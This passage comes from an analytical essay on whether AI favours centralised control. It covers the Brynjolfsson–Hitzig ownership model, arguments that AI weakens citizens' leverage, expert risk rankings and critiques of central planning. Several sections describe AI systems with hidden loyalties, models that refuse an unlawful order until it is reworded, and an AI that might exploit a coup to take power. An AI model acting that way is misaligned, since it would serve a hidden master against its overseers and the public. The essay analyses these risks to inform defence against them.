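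The model's mechanism differs from Harari's. In the model, all three parties end up cooperating, so they can coordinate both cafés no matter who owns them. With two managers, central ownership does better because it gives people better reasons to invest. In Harari's account, Soviet planning failed because the planners made bad choices.

### When local knowledge cannot move

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's objection. Each manager now has a second asset, her local knowledge, without which her café is worth nothing to anyone. If she cannot transfer that knowledge, headquarters can buy the ovens but still won't know what to bake.

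In the manager example, let λ be 1.5 again. If only she and headquarters take part, headquarters still brings the second café, but neither of them knows how to run it. There is nothing to coordinate, so her day is worth £600, as it would be under local ownership. She gets £300 + £100 = £400 under central ownership, compared with £460 as an owner. Headquarters has the same reason to invest either way, because the cafés are useless to it without the managers.

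If local knowledge cannot be transferred, local ownership therefore gives the larger surplus whatever the value of λ, and a larger gain from coordination is never a reason to centralise. Even if coordination multiplied the value of her effort by five, she would get £1,100 under central ownership and £1,160 as an owner.

If the manager can hand over her knowledge, it can pass to whoever buys the café. Each café and the knowledge needed to run it then form a single bundle, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. So codifying local knowledge removes an absolute obstacle to central ownership, but whether central ownership is better then depends on how much there is to coordinate.

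### Many managers and a limited centre

Headquarters may receive all the knowledge it wants and still have no time to use it. To allow for this, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider N managers, all alike, and a headquarters that can process at most K cafés in a round of decisions. The centre then wins if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With two managers and K = 2, this becomes 1 + 3α again. This condition is also sufficient but not necessary. The table gives the value λ has to exceed in a chain of ten cafés.

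| What a manager achieves alone (α) | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 8.1 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

In the middle row, if headquarters can handle only two of the ten cafés, central control is more efficient only when coordination makes effort more than six times as valuable. If headquarters can handle all ten, coordination needs to make effort only about a quarter more valuable. Few businesses could achieve the larger gain, but many might achieve the smaller one, so an increase in processing capacity alone could make central control more efficient.

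The formula includes N/K because of the harsh assumption that, when some of the managers are absent, a café that headquarters owns but cannot process adds nothing to the reward for effort. With K = 2, eight of the ten cafés add nothing, so the gain on the other two has to make up for them.

A sensible headquarters that could run only two cafés would own those two and leave the other eight to their managers. The model omits this option and compares only complete central ownership with complete local ownership. In slides with the same title as the paper, prepared for a workshop in September 2025, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) used a simpler version in which more information assets move to the centre as K rises. This version is more realistic and suggests a gradual shift in who decides, whereas the formula gives a sudden one.

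### How AI would act on the terms

AI enters the model in two places. It makes local knowledge easier to transfer, and it raises K.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways in which AI codifies knowledge. It makes written knowledge usable, for example by turning scanned archives and operating records into searchable text. It extracts tacit knowledge from records of people at work, such as transcripts of expert staff dealing with customers or sensor readings from a fleet of vehicles. And it finds patterns that no person knew, as in fraud detection and protein structure prediction. They contrast Hayek's "man on the spot" with Walmart's head office in Arkansas, where machine learning systems that draw on detailed sales data can now give the centre better information than a local shopkeeper has about surplus stock, half-empty lorries or a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream.

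Hayek used surplus stock and half-empty vehicles as examples of local knowledge, but scanners and tracking devices now routinely record both. This is evidence that a central authority can now collect some of the knowledge he thought it could not. It is weaker evidence about things that go unrecorded unless someone notices them, such as a regular customer who has begun to look elsewhere.

AI can also move knowledge from headquarters to local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that if AI codifies what headquarters knows, local managers may no longer need headquarters. *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb's published discussion of their paper, makes this a main objection. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that where λ is high and α is low, the advantages of coordination still favour the centre. But a manager who gains access to headquarters' skills can do more alone, so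 α should rise, and every increase in α raises the threshold.

Hayek's kind of knowledge also goes out of date, so somebody has to keep renewing it. The model allows for this in part, because managers go on investing under central ownership, but it leaves out people who stop learning because a machine gives them good enough answers. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model that possibility in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). If AI advice is accurate enough, and people readily cut back their own effort in response, the stock of general knowledge can eventually vanish, even though each person still receives good advice. In the same paper's model, better pooling of the knowledge that people produce always makes society better off. A centre that collects what people know therefore does good, but it may run down its own supply of knowledge if its advice is so convenient that people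 stop finding things out.

The other change is in K. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits of information a second, a limit they regard as more or less fixed. By contrast, the language models of 2024 and 2025 could take in between 200,000 and a million tokens, or word fragments, at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig equate this to hundreds of pages at the low end and a couple of thousand at the high end. Retrieval systems let a model look up relevant facts in a much larger store. Faster methods of running models cut the time and cost of each answer, and some newer designs reduce computation by activating only the parts of a model needed for a problem.

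These figures measure how much a machine can read and how quickly. K is the number of local operations that a headquarters can both take in and act on, and acting may involve people, lorries and suppliers that move no faster than before. But reading is clearly one of the bottlenecks, and the one Harari blamed for the Soviet failure.

A rise in K also helps the centre only if N, the number of things to coordinate, does not rise with it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention that machines may themselves add to the contingencies that someone has to consider. In the formula, the threshold depends mainly on the ratio of N to K. With α at 0.2, raising K from 2 to 20 and N from 10 to 100 lowers the threshold only from 6.2 to 6.0.

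### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that managers cannot form a group of their own, so it excludes coordination without headquarters, such as two café owners sharing a delivery van. It also excludes Hayek's price system, through which owners who have never met adjust to one another. The paper therefore reproduces Hayek's reason for leaving decisions to the man on the spot, but leaves out his account of how those separate decisions fit together.

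Excluding direct cooperation between the two managers favours the centre. If they could work together, and doing so multiplied what each could achieve alone by the same λ, the method used above would give the condition λ > (1 + 2α)/(1 − α). The threshold would rise from 1.6 to 1.75 when α is 0.2, and from 2.5 to 4 when α is 0.5. The rise is larger at the higher α because owners who can achieve more without headquarters gain more from cooperating with each other.

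The model also assumes that locally owned cafés gain nothing from coordination unless every owner takes part, which makes a much larger difference in big organisations. If nine of ten owners agree to follow a schedule that headquarters draws up and the tenth refuses, the nine get no coordination gain, although headquarters could get the full gain from the same nine cafés if it owned them. If any group with headquarters and at least two cafés could obtain the gain, the threshold with full processing capacity would be 1 + αN(N + 1)/2. For two managers that is still 1 + 3α, but for ten managers with α at 0.2 it is 12, compared with 1.24 under the published formula.

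Much therefore depends on whether independent owners can commit to a common plan. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give reasons to doubt that they can. Local units may ignore how their decisions affect the rest of the system, and a contract between every pair of units would mean a great many contracts. They also argue that a hub is good at enforcing agreements, because it can shut a manager out of the whole network, while one manager can withhold only her own assets from another. But a hub can use that threat without owning anything. A franchisor, for example, can expel an owner who ignores the rules, so coordination in that case requires a hub but not central ownership.

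The model also uses a single λ for every combination of cafés, though two on the same street may have a good deal to coordinate and two as far apart as Aberdeen and Penzance almost nothing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that this symmetry is a strong assumption and suggest treating λ as a lower bound on the gains. That makes the condition very demanding, because if even one combination gains nothing, the lower bound is 1 and the centre fails the test whenever α is above zero. A more detailed model would probably favour putting cafés that affect one another into regional groups under common direction and leaving the rest separate.

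In the model, headquarters also makes no mistakes and obtains the full gain from every café it processes. In the 2018 essay, Harari describes a Palestinian labourer who, in October 2017, posted "Good morning" on Facebook beside a picture of himself with a bulldozer. A translation algorithm rendered the words as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him, then released him when they discovered the error.

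Errors by headquarters can change the result. Suppose joint direction multiplies the value of effort by 1.5 when headquarters is right but by only 0.5 when it is wrong. If headquarters is right 80 per cent of the time, the average multiplier is 1.3, which is above the threshold of 1.24 for ten cafés. If it is right 70 per cent of the time, the average is 1.2, and the condition fails. The average also does not reflect the risk of all ten cafés being wrong on the same day, which could bankrupt a chain that would have survived ten separate mistakes.

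The model also assumes that headquarters does not abuse its position. The parties choose the owner together at the start, and everyone later receives their share under the Shapley rule. Suppose instead that headquarters owned every café, held a copy of everything the managers knew, and could pay them less than the rule requires. Managers who expected this would invest less, and the advantage of central ownership would shrink. The model is a better guide to café chains than to dictatorships, because café managers can look for another employer, while most citizens cannot easily move to another state.

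The parties also need money to reach the best arrangement. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) points out in an account of Hart's work that the theory assumes whoever ought to own an asset can afford it. In practice, a headquarters with cheap finance may buy cafés that their managers would have run better, because the managers could not raise the money to buy them. Central ownership would then spread without being more efficient, so its growth would be weak evidence about λ.

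### Rare cases, delay and law

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that could keep decisions local. One is that some knowledge may be hard to codify. They wrote in 2025 that people were still better than machines at folding laundry and at reading faces and voices, and that systems that learn from past data can fail in rare situations because they have few examples to learn from. In medicine, rare cases are often those where a mistake does the most harm.

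They reply that relying on such limits disputes the premise of the volume, which assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work, and they expect people's remaining advantages to shrink. This defence of the model is fair, but it makes the paper's conclusion conditional on AI being able to absorb nearly all local knowledge. The paper leaves open how much a given system can absorb. Harari's argument complicates the point about rare cases. A local doctor may recognise an oddity absent from a model's training data, but only a very large database will contain records of a thousand similar patients.

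Delay is a more permanent obstacle. No signal travels faster than light, and links can fail, so a machine on the spot will sometimes react sooner and more reliably than a distant one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the examples of share trading, combat drones and vehicles on Mars, which must operate autonomously because instructions from Earth take minutes to arrive. But a signal can cross the world in a fraction of a second, which is fast enough for decisions such as how much bread a café should bake. The delay that worried Hayek was mostly the time people took to notice a change, report it and get an answer, and machines can greatly shorten it.

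Even an economy run entirely by AI might divide decisions among many systems. Contracts between machines would still be incomplete, so a local system might need the right to decide when something unforeseen happened. However, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies from 2025 in which a single strong AI agent did better than several working together. Those studies compare ways of carrying out a task, so they are little help in deciding who should own a business.

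Law can also keep decisions decentralised even when centralising them would be more efficient. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can prevent a company from pooling data, and licensing rules can require a human pilot or physician. People may also prefer a human judge or therapist, even where a machine would do as well. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson accept these points in their slides but treat them as matters of politics and law more than economics. They also warn in their paper that firms with concentrated economic power may gain influence over the policies meant to restrain them, so these matters are not completely separate from economics.

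Brynjolfsson and Hitzig forecast that these exceptions will cover a shrinking share of the economy, and that firms will grow larger, industries more concentrated and local managers less independent. They cite the growth of large American retail chains as early support. The abstract on the website of the National Bureau of Economic Research, the American organisation behind the volume, is slightly more cautious than the one in the September draft. In the draft, they write that powerful AI "shifts" the best place for control. In the later abstract, they write that it "can shift" it, and they add "choices" to the conditions that may still favour decentralisation.

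They also don't expect control to centralise steadily. Local decisions may do better in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty, when reacting quickly to local information is especially valuable. Hayek would hardly have considered these periods exceptions, because his argument was about change.

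## The case that AI makes concentrated power harder to check

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a café manager's share of the proceeds depends on what the business would lose without her. If a machine could do everything she does, the business would lose nothing and her share would fall to zero. Several writers fear that citizens could lose influence in a similar way. They think people have a say over governments and large companies partly because those organisations need them, so AI that did people's work would weaken that say even if every law stayed the same.

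### What rulers need other people for

A ruler needs many people to collect taxes, read reports and guard the border, and a chief executive depends on staff in the same way. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly, warn a target, talk to a newspaper or resign. Someone who wants to misuse an organisation therefore has to persuade, pay or frighten much of its staff, which is difficult and may fail. If AI did the work and always obeyed, that person would not need the staff's cooperation.

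The Soviet officials who tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB. They formally commanded overwhelming force, but units they had counted on would not storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed within three days.

Leaks work differently from refusals, because one leak can be enough to expose a plan. If 100 officials know about an illegal order and each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, independently of the others, the order has only a 13 per cent chance of staying secret. If five officials know, the chance is 90 per cent. Baran's condition about independence applies here too. If there is an even chance that the whole staff approves of the order and so won't leak it, it stays secret at least half the time, however many people know.

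A refusal usually has to spread before it stops a ruler, because he can replace one person who refuses. A soldier who disobeys alone will probably go to prison, but if half the regiment disobeys, there may be nobody willing to arrest them. So each soldier's decision depends on what he expects the others to do, and a ruler who seems to be losing can lose his army very quickly.

Surveillance also takes many people when humans do all the watching. Suppose a government wants to listen to an hour of telephone calls a day from each of a million citizens. It would need 125,000 listeners working eight-hour days, one for every eight citizens, and somebody to watch the listeners. If software transcribed the calls and passed on one hour in every thousand, 125 listeners would be enough. A government can find 125 loyal people much more easily than 125,000. Software can therefore weaken the check that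 comes from needing many people's cooperation well before machines can replace soldiers.

### Seizing power and drifting away from people

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines how a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who wrote it, think this could happen in an established democracy, and they describe three routes.

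A head of government or a general could openly and gradually replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him, so that he would need no human supporters for a coup. An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve the institution that uses it while really serving somebody else, such as the head of the company that made it. Army officers might install such a system in good faith. Finally, a few people in a company or government could have sole use of AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, cyberattack or designing weapons, and could use it to build up their power until nobody could resist them.

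These routes differ in how easily others can notice and resist them. A parliament can see a general replacing his soldiers and object before he finishes. If an AI system has a hidden loyalty, the people who would object do not know about it. If one group has exclusive access to capable AI, its opponents may know this and still be unable to stop it. All three routes require AI that can do the work of skilled staff, and the most dramatic versions require AI well beyond the best human experts.

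Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without anyone seizing it. They distinguish explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, from the influence people have because institutions cannot function without them. States need taxpayers, security forces and officials, and companies need workers and customers. Officials also have some discretion in how they apply rules. As AI replaces human work and thinking, these institutions have less reason to serve people, and the explicit controls may weaken too.

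A government that ignored an election today would risk strikes, resignations and soldiers staying in their barracks, and that risk is part of what makes it leave office when it loses. If machines did the work that these people do now, voters would have the same rights but less power to enforce them.

Changes in one area can also speed up changes in another. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power shapes culture and politics, and that changes in culture alter how people behave as voters and customers. A company that no longer needs many workers might use its money to lobby for rules that make it easier to replace them. No one has to intend the final result. Each ministry that automates an office may save money and provide a better service, and these gains are part of why the process is hard to stop.

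*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, from systemic risk, which comes from the way AI fits into society and which no single person intended. A coup is misuse, and gradual disempowerment is systemic. Officials can try to deny a coup plotter the AI systems he needs, but this wouldn't address gradual disempowerment, because it has no plotter. The two can also combine, since twenty years of well-meant automation would leave fewer people who could refuse to cooperate if someone then attempted a coup.

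In *AI-enabled coups*, a few people end up in charge. Kulveit and colleagues instead fear that humanity as a whole, including the politicians and executives who approved each step, could permanently lose its influence.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, draws on both lines of argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He writes that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that those people often have limits on how inhumane they are willing to be. He also writes that democracy rests partly on the economy's need for the population. He worries most about governments, above all China's, but he lists AI companies among those who might seize power. Unlike the other writers, he stresses that democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves against autocracies, though he wants them to rule out using it for mass surveillance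 and propaganda at home. He has an interest in democracies adopting AI because his company sells it, although his warning about AI companies runs against that interest.

These arguments are about risks and don't predict that the worst will happen. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), an essay by an Oxford economist, explores a future in which AI as capable as people concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI might also bring great abundance and freedom.

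### The parallel with oil

The best available evidence about states that do not depend on their people for revenue comes from countries rich in oil and minerals. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, starts from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to pay for schools, roads and reliable courts, because it collects more when workers earn more, while a government funded by oil can neglect most of its people and still collect its revenue. Drago and Laine expect AI that replaces labour to have the same effect on governments and companies. They also fear that it would keep today's distribution of power from changing, because people without capital would have no way to rise.

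They suggest watching where states get their revenue. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of the average revenue of OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If a rich democracy began to get most of its money from a few AI companies, its government would have less to lose from a general strike and much more to lose from offending those companies.

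But rulers with similar oil income can treat their people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor in the early 1970s, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and both later earned a little over 8,000 dollars a year per person from resources. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think rulers decide how to treat people partly by how much they fear for their own survival, and that a credible threat of revolt can lead them to build a welfare state.

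This complicates the parallel but does not clearly weaken the worry about AI. Omanis had little economic leverage over their ruler, but he still had to consider what they might do. Drago and Laine reply that AI could remove that constraint too, through better surveillance and autonomous weapons. If they are right, AI states would have fewer reasons than oil states to treat people well. But their reply assumes that machines could suppress a revolt, which is a much stronger assumption than that machines could do office work.

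Norway is the hopeful case. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, and its national fund now holds more than 300,000 dollars for each citizen. Research on other countries likewise finds that those with fairly strong democratic institutions before a discovery tended to keep them. That would favour today's democracies if AI were like oil. But the people who kept Norway's institutions working included civil servants, judges and journalists, and AI might be able to do their jobs, which oil could not.

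Drago and Laine propose developing technology that keeps people useful, along with technology that makes AI safer. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, look to leverage that people may already have, because AI companies need what journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users produce. One writer who withdraws her work has almost no effect, since a model learns from so many others, but if most writers withdrew together, the company would have to negotiate. Vincent and colleagues therefore propose organisations that bargain for large groups over how companies may use their members' information and what they must pay for it. They also want governments to confirm that such bargaining does not break competition law.

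It would be a new version of the strike, and would work only while AI companies needed new human information and could not get it elsewhere. Writers also cannot easily take back what a model has already learned. The organisations would be hubs themselves, and their members would need some way to check them.

### A tax agency with and without its staff

Suppose a government wants its tax agency to ruin the owner of a hostile newspaper. It has no evidence against her, but it can order an audit, demand money she does not owe, freeze her accounts and seize her printing presses. The table lists the people who would have to go along with this.

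| Step | Who must cooperate today | Who must cooperate after automation |
|---|---|---|
| Choose her for an audit | Analysts and a case manager | Whoever sets the system's instructions |
| Examine her accounts | Two or three inspectors | Nobody |
| Approve the demand | A lawyer and a senior official | One official, who may approve thousands at once |
| Freeze her accounts | Staff at her bank | Nobody, if the bank's software obeys the order |
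| Seize the presses | Bailiffs, drivers and perhaps police | The same people, until robots can do it |
| Hear her appeal | Judges and clerks | The same people, unless software replaces them |

Today perhaps twenty people take part in a case. An inspector can report that the accounts are in order, a lawyer can put her doubts in writing, and a bank clerk can ring a newspaper. Anyone who does the job properly will hold up an improper case, without needing to be a hero.

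Once the agency's office work is automated, it needs only the person who sets the instructions and the official who approves the results. Each additional case also takes almost no extra work, so a system that can audit one opponent can audit 10,000 overnight. To audit that many today, the agency would have to take thousands of inspectors off other work, and people would notice.

The engineers and judges who remain matter more than before. If the agency depends on a dozen engineers it cannot easily replace, they may have more power to stop an abuse than any inspector had. That would change if AI also maintained the system, or if the supplier maintained it from outside. The newspaper owner can win if judges still hear appeals and the government still obeys them. But the judges may have 10,000 appeals to hear, and the agency can freeze accounts faster than a court can release them.

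Officials can also abuse their discretion. An inspector who can ignore an unjust order can also take a bribe or pursue a private grudge, and a well-run automated agency might treat ordinary taxpayers more fairly. People could have good reasons to want such an agency and still regret it if a later government gave it unjust orders.

So it matters whether they could change their minds. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that handing work to AI does not by itself show that people have permanently lost control, because they may still be able to make the important decisions, replace the system and reform the institutions around it. A parliament could test this at the tax agency by asking whether people could run it for a month with the system switched off. If the last experienced inspector retired ten years ago, they probably could not, even if they are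 legally in charge.

### Rivals, records and refusals

Several companies make advanced AI, and whether they check one another depends on how many of them must agree to a request. Suppose there are five suppliers, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of agreeing to help a government with something improper. If the government needs all five, its chance of success is about 0.03 per cent. If it needs only one, its chance is about 67 per cent. In an ordinary market it needs only one, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, so having more suppliers makes the government more likely to find help.

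Competition helps in other ways. If several groups have equally good AI, nobody has exclusive access, and a rival's system may detect a plot or help people resist it. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that AI companies share their best systems with several outside bodies, and that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. The suppliers would check one another only if one supplier's system could block or expose what another's was doing. Five systems that each ran a separate ministry would not do that. Rivalry between countries protects a citizen even less if her government controls all the AI she encounters.

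A second objection is that machines can keep better records than people. A minister can give an order in a corridor and later deny it, but an automated agency can store every instruction and every step it took. An investigator could then find in minutes what would once have taken months of interviews, which could make some abuses easier to prove.

But a record helps only if someone outside the ruler's control can read it and act on it. The inspector who rings a newspaper does both without permission, usually before the harm is complete. If the government owns the records, it can hide them, delete them or decline to look. Good records therefore make audits and laws more useful but cannot replace them.

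The most promising objection is that developers can train AI to refuse unlawful orders. Davidson and colleagues themselves want AI companies to set rules against their systems helping with a coup, and to audit those systems for hidden loyalties. A system that followed such rules could be a better check than people, because bribes and threats to family would not influence it.

Even so, a model would fail differently from human officials. Suppose that 30 per cent of an agency's 1,000 officials would refuse a certain order. Those 300 refusals may or may not be enough to stop it. Now suppose that copies of one model fill all 1,000 posts, with a 90 per cent chance that they all refuse. The order is blocked nine times in ten, which is far better, but the tenth time all 1,000 copies obey. A ruler could also rephrase the order and try again. If each new wording had a separate 10 per cent chance of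 success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 65 per cent of the time. Human officials who received ten versions of the same order would probably start to talk about it.

Someone also has to decide what the system should refuse. If it refuses only unlawful orders, a ruler who can change the law can make his order lawful first. People sometimes refuse lawful orders they find monstrous, and a developer could train a system to do the same. But the developer would then have a kind of veto over an elected government. Whoever can retrain the system can also remove its refusals.

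Relying on AI is also dangerous for the ruler. One commenter on a forum post of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person who seizes power through AI has to trust it, and cannot easily use people to keep it under control. If the AI had aims of its own, his coup would have made it easier for the AI to take power. This might deter a sensible plotter, but people who attempt coups often underestimate the risks.

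Finally, human staff have often obeyed orders. In May 1989, Xu Qinxian, who commanded an army near Beijing, refused to lead it against protesters in the capital. The authorities replaced him, and his army took part in the killings in early June. They later imprisoned him. Kulveit and colleagues accept that states run by people have committed atrocities. People can also add to the harm a ruler orders, as when officials compete to please the ruler or neighbours denounce each other over old grudges.

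The need for human cooperation is therefore an unreliable check on rulers, but it can still be useful. It forces them to spend money on loyalty, to invent justifications that their own staff will believe, and sometimes to give up. When a ruler holds back an order because he fears his police would disobey it, he leaves little trace, so the historical record probably makes the check look weaker than it was. For the same reason, nobody has a good measure of how strong it was or how much people would lose if it disappeared.

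### How experts rank the risk

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The anonymity makes it harder for one famous person to dominate the discussion. They held three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

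For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

Power centralisation ranked fourth of the 24 risks, with an average severity of 3.47 out of 5. Dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for first at 3.49. This difference is too small for the exact order to mean much. The experts gave power centralisation an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing changes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 to 25 per cent.

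With precautions, the figure for power centralisation fell to 11 per cent. The risk from competition fell much further, from about 17 to 7 per cent. One expert said power centralisation might be so persistent because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to benefit from it, and technical fixes alone do not easily change that.

The researchers also asked everyone which three of the 24 risks worried them most. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5 per cent, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. If people had chosen at random, about 12.5 per cent would have picked each risk. This result adds to the severity ratings because it includes people from outside the field.

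The percentages need more caution than the ranking. Saeri and colleagues note that the participants had no known record as forecasters, that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. Power centralisation was also among the risks the experts disagreed about most. And the survey counted very different outcomes as catastrophes, including more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, and authoritarian rule that nobody could end.

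The item's full name was "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and its description mentioned increased inequality. An expert could therefore rate it highly because she expected a few companies to take most of the profits from AI, even if she thought governments would still need soldiers and tax inspectors.

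## The case that central control still fails with AI

A central authority that no one can restrain can still make bad decisions. Critics give three separate arguments that this will remain true however good AI becomes. The first is that much of what a planner needs to know does not exist until people trade, compete and experiment. The second is that a plan for a whole economy is too large to compute and has no agreed goal. The third is that people lie to rulers they fear, and an AI trained on what those people say and do will reproduce the lies.

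### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Some defenders of central planning thought computers would make it workable. Oskar Lange, Hayek's opponent in the 1930s, later called the market a "computing device of the pre-electronic age" and thought a computer could solve a planner's equations in under a second. The legal scholar Feng Xiang, quoted in Robson and Tosi's *AI and Political Economy*, claims that AI offers the first real alternative to market signals.

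The economist Lynne Kiesling argues in *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* that some of the facts a central planner would need do not exist in advance. Few people could say, without knowing the circumstances, what they would pay for a can of sparkling water. At an airport with a free drinking fountain, $1.99 may seem too much, and after a five-mile walk on a hot day, $1.49 may seem cheap. People find out what the water is worth to them when they have to choose, so a planner who surveyed them beforehand would be asking for something they did not yet know.

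Other knowledge exists, but its holders cannot put it into words. Kiesling borrows an example from the economist Don Lavoie, who pointed out that most cyclists cannot explain the physics that keeps them upright. Such knowledge used to be a strong argument against central planning, because planners needed written reports. The argument is weaker against machine learning, which can copy a skill from examples without anyone stating the rules. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay that sides with Hayek, concedes that machines can learn to drive this way. Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, used driving as an example of a skill that theory could not replace, but cars now drive themselves.

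The Cosmos Institute essay argues that AI will struggle with skills that depend on understanding people. A business owner asks his bank manager for more time to repay a loan, and she senses that something is wrong from his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he differs from earlier meetings. A bank could train a model on recordings of such meetings, but somebody would have to decide what to record, and might keep the transcript and the outcome of the loan but leave out the handshake. The essay also says that AI is good at chess but falters in complicated social games. One commenter replied that predictions of that form "have not had a great decade", which is fair. Recording everything is also getting cheaper, so a planner has less need to choose in advance what to keep.

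The problem of what to record is harder when nobody realises that a fact matters. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) describes a software developer who knows that part of a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it. The developer sees this as a technical detail and never mentions it to the managers who worry about privacy. The managers could have found out in a minute if they had known to ask. An AI system that read all the company's code might well find it, if someone had told it to look for threats to privacy.

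The better argument is that people create some knowledge by competing. In 1979 Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman, although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. According to the Cosmos Institute essay, no amount of data on what consumers said they wanted would have led to the Walkman, because people came to want one partly by seeing one. Sony could find out whether people would buy it only by making some and trying to sell them.

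Morita is an imperfect example of decentralisation, since he ran a large company and overruled his own staff. But in a market he did not need the agreement of a ministry or of his rivals, and Sony would bear much of the loss if he was wrong. As in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, an idea needs only one acceptance to be tried. If each of 100 independent firms has a 2 per cent chance of trying an odd idea, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. A planning board ten times as receptive as a single firm would have only a 20 per cent chance of trying it.

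A planning board could also run experiments, such as testing ten products in ten towns, without waiting for ten entrepreneurs. But it would choose all ten products and decide which had failed. To get the variety of a market, it would have to let people pursue ideas it thought foolish and give them the resources they needed, which would mean giving up much of its control.

Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, makes a similar case based on the limits of prediction. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025), he doubts that AI will soon be able to predict a coin flip, and thinks it is even less able to predict systems whose parts keep influencing one another. But firms cannot predict such systems either, so unpredictability favours a market only because its members can make different bets. A planner who reacts quickly also may not need to predict much.

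None of this proves that planning is impossible. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, thinks the debate has revived because neither Mises nor Hayek gave a clear and conclusive argument that planning is impossible in principle. An economy could also be much more centralised than today's without being totally planned. Another commenter on the Cosmos Institute essay suggests that AI might make society more like a human body. The body is not centrally planned, because individual cells do most of its work, but it is far more centralised than an ant colony.

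Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict a shift of that kind. The argument from undiscovered knowledge does not rule it out, but suggests that it would become more costly as it went on. A giant retailer can plan its own warehouses partly because it buys from suppliers at market prices and can copy what its rivals discover. If it absorbed the suppliers and rivals, it would have to replace those prices with its own guesses and would have no one left to copy. Nobody has measured how much competition an economy needs to keep producing these prices and discoveries.

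### The size of the plan

A planner who had all the facts would still have to calculate a plan from them. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, works out how long that would take. Shalizi wrote it in response to *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about the Soviet mathematicians and economists who hoped to plan the economy by computer.

Their method was linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich helped to invent. The planner lists every quantity to be decided, such as how many towels to make, and every limit, such as the supply of cotton. The computer then searches for the quantities that have the greatest total value without exceeding any limit. With n quantities and m limits, the number of steps that the best general methods need is roughly proportional to

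(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε),

where ε is the error the planner will accept. If the numbers of quantities and limits grow together, the work grows as the power 3.5 of the size of the problem. A problem a thousand times as large therefore takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, counting particular types of ball bearing separately. In 2012 a good program could solve a planning problem with that many quantities on a desktop computer in a few minutes. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to a shopper in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With 1,000 locations, it has 12 billion quantities. Even if the smaller problem took only one second, as Shalizi generously supposed, the larger one would take about a thousand years. If each product came in a million versions, distinguished by place and date,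 the calculation would take 10²¹ times as long as the original.

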